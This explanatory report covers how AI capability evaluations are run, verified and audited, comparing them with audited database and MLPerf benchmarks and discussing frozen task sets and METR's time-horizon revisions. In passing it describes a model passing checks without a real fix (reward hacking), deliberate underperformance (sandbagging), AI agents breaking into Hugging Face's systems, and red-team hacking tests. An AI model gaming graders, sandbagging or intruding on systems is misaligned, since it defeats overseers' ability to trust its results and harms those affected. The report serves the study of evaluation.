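# Independent testing, fixed task sets and auditing in AI capability evaluation

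## What a capability evaluation is and who runs it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. The tester gives the system a set of tasks, such as repairing faulty software or answering questions about viruses, and reports how many it completes. Companies quote the results when they sell their models. Companies and governments also use results on more worrying subjects, chiefly biological weapons and computer intrusion, to judge whether a model is safe to release. Finding out whether a model would try to break into a server without instructions requires different tests, because that is a tendency rather than a capability. The companies that build the models, usually called developers, run many capability evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators and government institutes run others, and since the autumn of 2026 some outside assessors have worked inside the companies.

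### One task from start to finish

In an invented but typical example, an open-source calendar program shows weekly meetings an hour late after the clocks change, and a user reports the fault. A test designer copies the program's source code, as it was before anyone repaired it, onto an isolated virtual computer and attaches the user's report. The designer also writes a script of fourteen checks. Three fail on the faulty code and should pass after a repair. The other eleven already pass and should keep passing, so that a repair that breaks something else does not count. The code, the report and the script make up one task. A task set is the exact list of tasks in an evaluation, with their files and graders, and here it would contain a few hundred tasks. It is fixed if every system under test faces the same one.

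A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs surrounding software, called the harness, to open the files. The harness sends the model the complaint, some instructions and a list of tools, here a command line and a file editor. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the virtual computer and returns the output, and the model writes its next command. This loop continues until the model signals that the repair is finished or the budget runs out. The budget is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, money and attempts that the tester allows, here perhaps two million tokens and one hour.

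Each such attempt is called a trial, and the record of everything the model wrote and did during it is called the transcript. After the trial, the grader determines whether the model completed the task. Here the grader is the script, and the model passes only if all fourteen checks succeed. The script doesn't check how the model got there, so a model that found the checks and wrote code only to satisfy them would also pass, and somebody would have to read the transcript to find out.

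Models vary from one trial to the next, so testers often run several trials of each task. If the model passes three trials out of five, the task contributes 0.6 to the average. With $N$ tasks and $n$ trials of each, and with $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 when trial $j$ of task $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the headline score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_{ij}$$

For 200 tasks and five trials each, 640 passes in 1,000 trials give a score of 64%.

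That 64% depends on the harness, budget and grader as well as the model. If the tester allows half an hour instead of an hour, every trial in which the model needed fifty minutes becomes a failure. The score also applies to only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers save many checkpoints, and the one they give a tester before release may not be the one customers get.

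Coding suits this kind of test because a program can do the grading. A program can also grade "capture the flag" security exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target computer. Open-ended questions are harder to grade. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes using a second language model as the grader, giving it a marking scheme written by subject experts, and calibrating its marks against those of human experts. The institute still advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone. When these tests produce a surprising result, it has specialists probe the model by hand, and it may study how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

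### Five arrangements

Somebody has to choose the tasks, run the trials, pay for them and decide what to publish. In practice, these jobs are divided up in five ways.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tasks | Who runs them | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The developer invites an outside evaluator before release | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Evaluator, with access that the developer grants | Varies; the developer may offer a fee or free use of the model | Evaluator writes; the developer may hold a right of approval |
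| An outsider tests the released model | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| A government institute tests the model | Institute | Institute | Government; the developer supplies any early access | Institute, within security and commercial confidentiality |
| An outside assessor works inside the company | Assessor and developer agree on a scope | Assessor, largely on the developer's systems | Varies; the developer supplies equipment and computing | Assessor writes; the developer may require redactions |

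Developers test on a scale that few others can match. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how, in 2024, Newton Cheng of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to hack into a simulated computer or website. His team ran thousands of such tests in one month. The public usually learns the results from a system card, a report that a developer issues with a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these reports can give little detail about how the developer arrived at its results. Readers also cannot know which tests the staff ran but left out.

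The best-known invited evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, as she told TIME for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR (2026) used its own suite of software tasks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the model's raw chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before it answers) and a harness setup guide. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its write-up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents such approval as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the outputs of an unreleased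 model count as its confidential information. The company offers all its outside assessors compensation, which some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the result. METR takes no fee but accepts access and free tokens.

An outside evaluator that waits until a model is released needs no permission. It chooses the tasks, pays for the testing and decides what to publish. If the model is commercial, however, the evaluator gets only the access any customer gets, with the safeguards switched on, and its findings come too late to affect the decision to release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its own evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, labelling twelve as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. All three were of Chinese models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

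Government institutes work mostly by voluntary agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute starts from a path to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, works out which abilities an attacker would need from a model and builds tasks to measure them. It writes up its methods and a draft report before it receives the model. In 2024 it and its American counterpart ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. A state body can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, but it still depends on what the developer provides and when. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British institute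 could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked before GPT-5.5 was released. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they did.

Assessors began to work inside the companies only in late 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce,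 describes tighter terms. Transluce takes no payment and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

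Assessors inside a company also do more than measure capability. As part of its work, for example, Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a model's developer announces the 64% from the coding example. If an outsider tests the model on a different task set and reports a new figure, that is another evaluation. It might make the 64% more or less believable, but it would not settle whether the figure was right. That takes verification, which means checking a reported result, either by re-running the original tasks under the original conditions or by counting the results in the transcripts. Anyone with the necessary files can do this, including a colleague of the original testers. An audit must be done by an outside party with access to evidence that the public cannot see. The auditor decides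 whether a stated claim is true or whether the developer met a stated standard. For the 64%, an auditor might check whether the developer counted all its trials and whether the checkpoint it tested was the one it released.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, makes a similar distinction in different terms. It calls an outsider's check of the developer's own work "confirmation", and an outsider's use of different methods "robustness". Its account does not cover auditing. Confirmation can consist of a review, without any new tests. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its staff retrained them for misuse to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked them to review the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations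 it rejected.

METR came nearer to an audit when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. That section argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating AI research was low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged, among other things, whether the report gave enough information to support its major claims, and tried to mark each place where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence. The review had no outside standard for Anthropic to meet, as older kinds of audit do. The State of AI, an industry website, describes examinations of companies under criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A licensed firm with no stake in the result does the work and is itself peer reviewed, and its report lists the scope, the period, the procedures and any exceptions. Auditors in other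 fields also grade how much assurance they give, a practice that AI testers have only begun to adopt.

People confused these activities early on. After METR's first work with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, some people took it for an auditor. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, writing that it had not "audited" either model. Its work consisted of informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. It lacked three things people would expect of an audit: a right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, a formal agreement that those findings would bear on the release, and enough access for a proper evaluation. The AI Security Institute similarly says that the science is too young for its tests to certify a system as safe.

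### What each party knows and wants

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They know them best, which matters because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. Outside testers recognise this, and the British institute asks for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, including about how to get the most out of the model. Developers can also test earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually received the final checkpoint shortly before release, when a model may already have been in use inside the company for months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could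 have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests. A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell the model, so staff have every reason to draw out its best performance. On a test of help with biological weapons, they benefit from a low score, which lets the company release the model without costly safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR observed in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers had been relying implicitly on low scores to justify their releases. This incentive can distort a result even if nobody cheats. A team that stops trying new prompts after a week because the launch date is near will report a lower figure than a team that carries on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints, companies in a race can easily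 do "motivated reasoning" and cut the testing a little short. Developers partly acknowledge the problem. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for using outside testers. Anthropic's main reason, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see that evidence and report on it.

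Outside evaluators sell no model and gain nothing from a low danger score, but they often have too little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release and got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, twenty or more business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The British institute estimates that even the lightest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results, and that a thorough examination by experts takes several weeks more. Four days is enough to run tests prepared in advance, but it leaves little time for elicitation, where developers already have the advantage. The former OpenAI researcher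 Daniel Kokotajlo blames bargaining power, which he thinks the companies hold entirely and will keep until the law requires outside testing.

Outsiders also have interests. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026 as its first assessor with employee-like access, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its products. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics attack evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Robin Bloomfield, who founded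 a British safety consultancy, told NPR that some of these ties are hard to avoid. Anyone who knows enough to test these systems has probably worked with their developers.

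## How audited computer benchmarks work

Companies that sell database systems, like AI developers that run their own evaluations, test their own products and advertise the results. Many do so under the rules of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body that publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests of how fast a computer system does a defined job. A vendor cannot publish an official TPC result until an independent auditor or a review board has certified it. TPC (2024) sets out the procedure in version 6.20 of its policies.

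### From specification to ruling

TPC-C, a benchmark the council first released in 1992, imitates the order desk of a wholesale company. Simulated clerks at simulated terminals enter orders, record payments, look up earlier orders, process deliveries and check stock. The score, measured in tpmC, is the number of new orders the system completes per minute while also handling the other work and staying within response-time limits. Sixteen companies, including IBM, Oracle and Hewlett-Packard, worked on the specification. Today, council members usually get 60 days to comment on a draft specification. It becomes a standard if at least two-thirds of members vote and two-thirds of the voters approve. If a later revision changes the workload so much that old and new results are no longer comparable, the council raises the first digit of the version number.

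TPC's *Submission Checklist* requires a company that wants an official result to hire an auditor before it starts its performance runs. The company chooses an auditor from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. An auditor who depends on clients for income has a reason to be lenient, but TPC controls who is on the list. Candidates normally take a written exam with a pass mark of 85%, serve an apprenticeship under a certified auditor and have an interview. TPC's member companies, many of which compete with the auditor's future clients, then vote on whether to certify the candidate and can later revoke the certificate.

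The vendor sets up the database and runs the test. The auditor checks the hardware, software and prices against the specification, judges whether the test method is sound and examines the output of each run. This may require a site visit. If the auditor has seen most of the setup before and the vendor has automated its tests, the auditor may need to check only what has changed. The auditor concentrates on the method and the vendor vouches for the information it provides, so the council says that an audit does not guarantee compliance. A satisfied auditor signs a letter of attestation. Everything else the auditor saw stays confidential unless the vendor releases it. A vendor can therefore drop a disappointing run without telling the public, much as an AI developer can leave a test out of its system card.

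The vendor files a full disclosure report with the result. For an audited benchmark, the report contains the source code, the configuration files, any outside price quotations and the auditor's letter, in enough detail for another member to recreate the result. One report (TPC, 1996) includes the code of the program that simulated the clerks. Another (TPC, 2000) records 20,123.7 tpmC for a Sun server and a repeat run that differed by less than 0.1%. It also lists average and maximum response times, including one new order that took almost 82 seconds. Competitors may copy the code and tuning in these reports for their own TPC tests.

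The vendor pays a filing fee of $1,250 if it is a member or $2,500 if it is not, and the council posts the result on its website. The vendor can then advertise the result while it is under review. For the next 60 days, any member may object that the result breaks a particular clause of the specification. If the product is not yet on sale, a further review period runs until 60 days after it becomes available and covers whatever reviewers could not examine at first. The review continues even if the vendor withdraws the result.

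The vendor has seven days to answer an objection. If the answer does not settle the matter, a technical board of representatives from seven members hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full membership votes on a binding ruling. Suppose a vendor has claimed 1,000,000 tpmC and a breach of the rules added 30,000 to the figure. That exceeds the council's limit of 2%, so the result is non-compliant. The council withdraws it, marks it as withdrawn on the public list for 120 days, and requires the vendor to stop using it in marketing. A breach that added 5,000 would normally count as an insignificant deviation, and the vendor would have 30 days to publish an explanation that states the size of the effect. Some failures, such as a database that loses orders, make a result non-compliant whatever their effect on speed.

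### Why some benchmarks can do without an auditor

TPC-C belongs to the council's enterprise class, in which each vendor writes its own implementation of the specification. Vendors may use different database designs and code, and any of them could misread a rule or skip a resource-intensive step. Every enterprise result therefore needs a certified auditor to inspect what the vendor built, often with access to its staff and machines.

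In the express class, the council supplies a software kit that implements all the required functions, and the vendor must run it. The kit also writes log files that a reviewer can check remotely, so a board of at least three people who know the benchmark can certify the result, normally within ten business days. The benchmark's subcommittee appoints the board, and a vendor may not review its own result. Some express benchmarks have requirements that the kit does not test, and the council may demand an auditor for those.

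### A workload that grows with the claim

A vendor could cheat on a speed test by using a database small enough to fit in fast memory. TPC-C prevents this by tying the size of the database to the score. Size is measured in warehouses, each with ten terminals, 30,000 customers and 100,000 stock records. *Brief summary of TPC-C*, a short tutorial, explains that the simulated clerk pauses to type and think before each transaction. Because of these pauses, each warehouse can produce at most 12.86 new orders per minute, even if the database answers instantly (TPC, 2010, revision 5.11 of the specification). New orders make up about 45% of the transactions, so at that rate each terminal starts a transaction every 21 seconds.

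A vendor that wants a higher score therefore has to add warehouses. The specification also sets a floor of 9 tpmC per warehouse, which stops vendors from configuring far more warehouses than the system can keep busy. For a claimed throughput $T$, the number of warehouses $W$ must satisfy

$$\frac{T}{12.86} \le W \le \frac{T}{9}$$

Practitioners sometimes use a rounder figure of 1.2 orders per minute for each terminal, or 12 per warehouse. OpenLink Software's *Omissions, Exceptions from the Definition*, for example, pairs a result of 1,200 tpmC with 1,000 users. For a claim of 1,000,000 tpmC, the three rates give:

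| New orders per minute per warehouse | Warehouses | Terminals |
|---|---|---|
| 12.86 (maximum) | about 77,800 | about 778,000 |
| 12 (rule of thumb) | about 83,300 | about 833,000 |
| 9 (minimum) | about 111,100 | about 1,111,000 |

The rule of thumb gives a permitted size slightly above the minimum. With 83,300 warehouses, the database holds about 2.5 billion customers and 8.3 billion stock records. At the specification's typical record lengths, the initial tables take up about 5.7 terabytes before any indexes. The vendor's price must also include enough storage for 60 days of business at the claimed rate.

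### Official and derived results

Anyone may adapt a TPC benchmark for research or internal testing, but the council prohibits public comparisons between results from these "derived" tests and official results. The council explains in a summary of its fair-use rules (TPC, 2019) that readers of an official comparison should know that each result has been audited or reviewed and that customers can buy the systems, or will be able to within six months. A derived result offers neither assurance, and its workload may also differ. For example, the simulated clerks in OpenLink's test kit start a new transaction as soon as the last one finishes, without the pauses that TPC-C requires, so a small database can produce a very high score.

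Anyone who publishes a derived result must put "Derived from" before the benchmark's name, list every departure from the specification and state that the result is not comparable with official ones. They also may not use the unit tpmC. The council can fine members who break the fair-use rules up to $10,000 and, in the most serious cases, expel them.

### MLPerf

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, applies similar methods to AI hardware and software. It measures how quickly a system can train an AI model or run a finished one (inference). insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) explains that the inference tests measure the system's speed. They do not measure what the models can do.

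Entrants choose between a closed division, where they compete on hardware and software alone, and an open division for new architectures and model designs (AIwire, 2025). Closed entries in the inference tests must pass extra compliance runs. Some of these tests also require at least 99% or 99.9% of a target accuracy, so that a company cannot gain speed by making the model less accurate. Under MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines*, open entries have no minimum accuracy or compliance runs and can use almost any model, provided that the entrant measures and reports its accuracy on the right data.

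Under MLPerf's rules, entrants review each other's submissions before the results are published. They all submit code and logs to a shared private repository on the same day. In a typical schedule, objections and audit results are due a week later. The entrants respond in the second week, and the review committee settles the remaining disputes. By the middle of the third week, entrants must file their final code and decide whether to withdraw any results, and the scores become public in the fourth. Each company on the committee may vote on its own entry. MLCommons accepts this because competitors sit on the same committee, a principle it calls "balance of interests". The committee deliberates confidentially and may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% if the company agrees to correct it next time.

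MLPerf also has auditors. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lists the steps an auditor must document and allows the auditor to examine anything else that looks suspicious. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* have a rule similar to the TPC's ban on mixing official and derived results. Companies may compare MLPerf results only with other compatible MLPerf results, and must make clear any difference in division or verification.

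### How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

An AI developer could adopt much of this procedure by publishing the rules of a capability evaluation in advance, having an outsider certify the result before announcing it, and giving competitors a fixed period to object. The difficulties come from the differences between a database and a language model.

The TPC can publish its whole test because a database cannot memorise the answers. Vendors can still tune a product to the benchmark, so the TPC-C specification bans "benchmark specials", features that improve the score without helping real customers. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the vendor documents and supports the feature and whether anyone uses it outside the benchmark. An engineer has to build such a feature, and an auditor can look for it in the product. But a language model can learn test answers from its training text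 without anyone at the company intending it, and this is hard to detect by inspecting the weights. Publishing an AI test's tasks and solutions would let outsiders repeat the test, but it can also make the test unreliable for the next model.

Database vendors want high scores for their own products, so auditors and competitors look mainly for inflated ones. But a company that tests another vendor's product without permission gains nothing from the best possible score, so the TPC has a special rule for this case. The result goes through 60 days of internal review before publication, and members may object that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models for dangerous abilities, because a low score helps them. But a database vendor knows its product and has good reason to protest if a competitor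 tests it badly. When an AI developer makes too little effort on a test of its own model, the people best placed to notice work for the company that benefits. Unlike a database, the model itself might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Output is also usually easier to judge for a database than for an AI model. In one TPC-C test, the tester crashes the system in the middle of a run, restarts it and checks that every order it had confirmed is still there. Software repairs that a script can check are almost as easy to judge, but open-ended answers are not. AI scores also vary more between runs. A 2% limit makes sense for a server whose repeat run differs by 0.1%, but 2% of the invented 64% coding score is only 1.3 percentage points, and chance alone might move the score by that much.

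A database's speed also depends on how well its engineers tune it, so the TPC attaches the score to the complete system, including its hardware, software, settings and price. That is enough for a buyer comparing products, although the council warns buyers not to assume that the result will carry over to other work. A government asking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has a harder question, because it needs to know the most the model could do, including with prompts and tools the tester never tried. Even if an auditor confirmed that the developer ran the test as reported, the model might have scored much higher with better elicitation.

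## Fixing the task set

Companies that publish TPC-C results all make the same kind of claim, but AI testers make several kinds, and tasks that support one may be useless for another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three: that a model can do something when people make a serious effort to draw out its best performance, that one model does better than another under the same conditions, and that a model's safeguards withstand a particular kind of attack.

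To find the most a model can do, the tester needs some tasks that the model fails. If it passes them all, the score shows only that its limit is higher. To compare systems, the tester must give them all the same tasks, grader and budget. A test of safeguards needs requests that the model ought to refuse and a description of the attacker, because safeguards that stop a teenager may not stop an expert who has a month to try.

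METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Before listing its five tasks, METR stated these two questions and said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

### From the claim to the tasks

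Next, the tester has to define the ability being tested. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* as guidance for outside evaluators. It covers existing tests that a program or a language model can grade, but not tests of safeguards or of agents (models that work through long tasks with tools). Much of the advice applies to agents too.

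The network wants a definition precise enough to test, with a list of what it excludes. "Repairing software" is too vague. "Repairing a reported fault in an open-source program, given the user's report and no chance to question the user" is better, and it makes clear that the result will not cover writing new programs. The network also advises testers to measure different skills separately. If half the fault reports were in German, a low score might reflect poor German rather than poor programming.

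When choosing among existing benchmarks, testers should read some of the tasks and note whether they measure the ability directly or only something related to it. Tasks that every model passes, or every model fails, don't show which models are more capable. Results from a varied set are less likely to depend on a quirk shared by many tasks, and human scores on the same tasks help readers judge whether a score of 10% is good or bad. The network also warns that testers who use automatic grading may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can grade instead of the ability they care about.

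The mix of tasks can matter as much as their quality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At those rates, the agents would score about 69% on a set of 80 monitoring tasks and 10 of each other kind, but about 31% if the set had 80 serving-code tasks and 10 of each other kind. A tester who wants to make a claim about research work in general therefore has to choose how much of each kind to include and justify that choice.

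### Freezing and labelling the set

Testers also need tasks to practise on. The network recommends dividing the set into three groups that share no tasks: two to five tasks for trying things by hand, 70–80% of the set for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score alone. Adjusting a prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score may result in a prompt that suits only those tasks. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its percentages are only a starting point. METR instead adjusts its set-up on a small group of tasks and keeps a larger one for the final test.

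The tester then freezes the set, which means keeping every file that could affect a result exactly as it is. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of coding tasks, these files include each task's problem description, list of requirements, container (a packaged copy of the program with all the other software it needs) and two groups of checks like those in the calendar example. If the calendar program relied on a library of time-zone rules, and its container downloaded the newest version before each trial, an update in March might fix the fault or break one of the checks. Models tested in February and April would then get different tasks under the same name. If a language model grades the answers, the tester must also freeze that model's version and the marking scheme it uses.

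The frozen set needs a version number. The network suggests a three-part number, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes after a major redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after bug fixes. Even a bug fix can turn a failure into a pass, so the tester should also state which versions' scores can be compared.

Someone could alter a file without changing its version number, but a cryptographic hash makes the change detectable. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a string of 64 characters, however large the file. The same contents always produce the same hash, and a tiny change produces a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are $2^{256}$ possible hashes, or roughly $10^{77}$, and nobody knows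 a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

The tester can calculate a hash for every file, put the hashes in a list, hash the list and publish that single result before the run. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation, and a matching result shows that the files have not changed since publication. This works for secret tasks as well, because a hash does not reveal the contents. However, someone could work out the contents of a very short file by hashing every possible version. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only about a million possible versions, which a computer could hash in moments. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and keeping the string secret until the check.

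A matching hash does not prove that the tester used those files in the run, so a checker also needs the records of the trials. The network advises testers to keep full logs, along with the model version, the settings and the "commit hash", which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code.

Testers should also settle the rules for leaving tasks out before they see any results, because afterwards they can easily find good reasons to drop the tasks a favoured model failed. For instance, they might run the known correct solution to each task on their own machines and drop any task whose solution fails there. Every remaining task then counts. If a machine crashes during a trial, the tester repeats the trial once, and a second crash counts as a failure. The network recommends preregistration, which means writing the plan and a draft report in advance, as the AI Security Institute does.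 If someone later finds a faulty task, the tester can publish the score both with and without it.

### How developers ran SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair tasks from open-source projects, and for a long time AI developers quoted its score more prominently than any other coding score. The tasks were public and fixed, but developers ran them in different ways, and Anthropic changed its method for nearly every release after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

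| Developer | Models | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks; command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same as Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
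| OpenAI | o3-mini and later models | 477 tasks; average of 4 trials |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 tasks; command line, file tool and submission tool; average of 10 trials |

OpenAI kept the same method, as far as its descriptions show, until it abandoned the benchmark because of faulty tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, attributes the 23 missing tasks in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini to infrastructure problems. Google gave few details of its methods for Gemini 2.5 but has since published a separate document on them. Differences in the number of trials matter least, because averaging more trials makes a score steadier without tending to raise or lower it. Tools and reasoning can change what a model can do, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 printed scores from several of these set-ups in one table, where only those for Opus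 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable.

These changes can happen without bad faith. A team might plan ten trials, lose three to a technical fault and report five to avoid delaying a release. But the reader sees two percentages under the same benchmark name and mistakes the difference for progress.

The effect of missing tasks is easy to calculate. If a system solves $k$ of the $m$ tasks it attempts, and the full set has $N$ tasks, its score on the full set must satisfy

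$$\frac{k}{N} \le S \le \frac{k+(N-m)}{N}$$

Suppose a system solves 380 of 477 tasks, or 79.7%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 76.0% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.6% if it solved them all. The score would stay close to 79.7% only if the missing tasks were about as hard as the rest. There is no particular reason to expect that, because tasks that break a company's test machines are not a random sample.

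Suppose a rival solves 391 of 489 tasks, or 80.0%. Its score on all 500 tasks would be between 78.2% and 80.4%. The rival appears to lead by 0.3 points, but either system could have the higher score on the full set. The two companies' sets share at least 466 tasks, however, and a reader could compare the systems on those if each company published its result for every task.

### Changing the set without breaking the series

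A tester who needs to change a task set can issue a new version, run older models on it and keep the old and new scores separate. METR did most of this in January 2026, when it revised the tasks behind its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to attempt it, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

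For the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the test software, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. These are some of the results, in minutes:

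| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR had also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed. To check whether the new software or the new tasks had changed the scores, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Two of them did significantly better in Vivaria. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and the results were almost identical, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that the new tasks and chance accounted for most of the change.

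The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so progress looked faster. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, equivalent to growing about 6.9 times a year instead of 4.6. The two series covered mostly the same models, which had not improved in the meantime, though an online essay, *METR Time Horizons*, treated the faster estimate as the most important news in the update. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty and therefore reflected a slightly different trend. It also considered them better tasks, so the faster figure may be closer to the truth. Even so, the difference between an old score for one model and a new score for the next is not a valid measure of progress.

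METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it tracks the results, keeps the two versions as separate series. The page also has a dated list of changes, including a March 2026 correction of an error in the statistical analysis. That error affected the published horizons although no task had changed, which is a good reason to give the analysis a version number too.

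### When to renew the tasks

A frozen set lets a reader compare this year's model with last year's, but it becomes less informative as models improve. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding where its successes give way to failures, and a model that solves nearly every task provides few failures to use. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Within weeks of releasing version 1.1 of its task set, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and by May it warned on its tracking page that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A public set also becomes less trustworthy with age, because its answers have more time to leak into training data.

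METR renewed its tasks again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Keeping the old task set could not have revealed this weakness, because all of its tasks had answers that a program could check.

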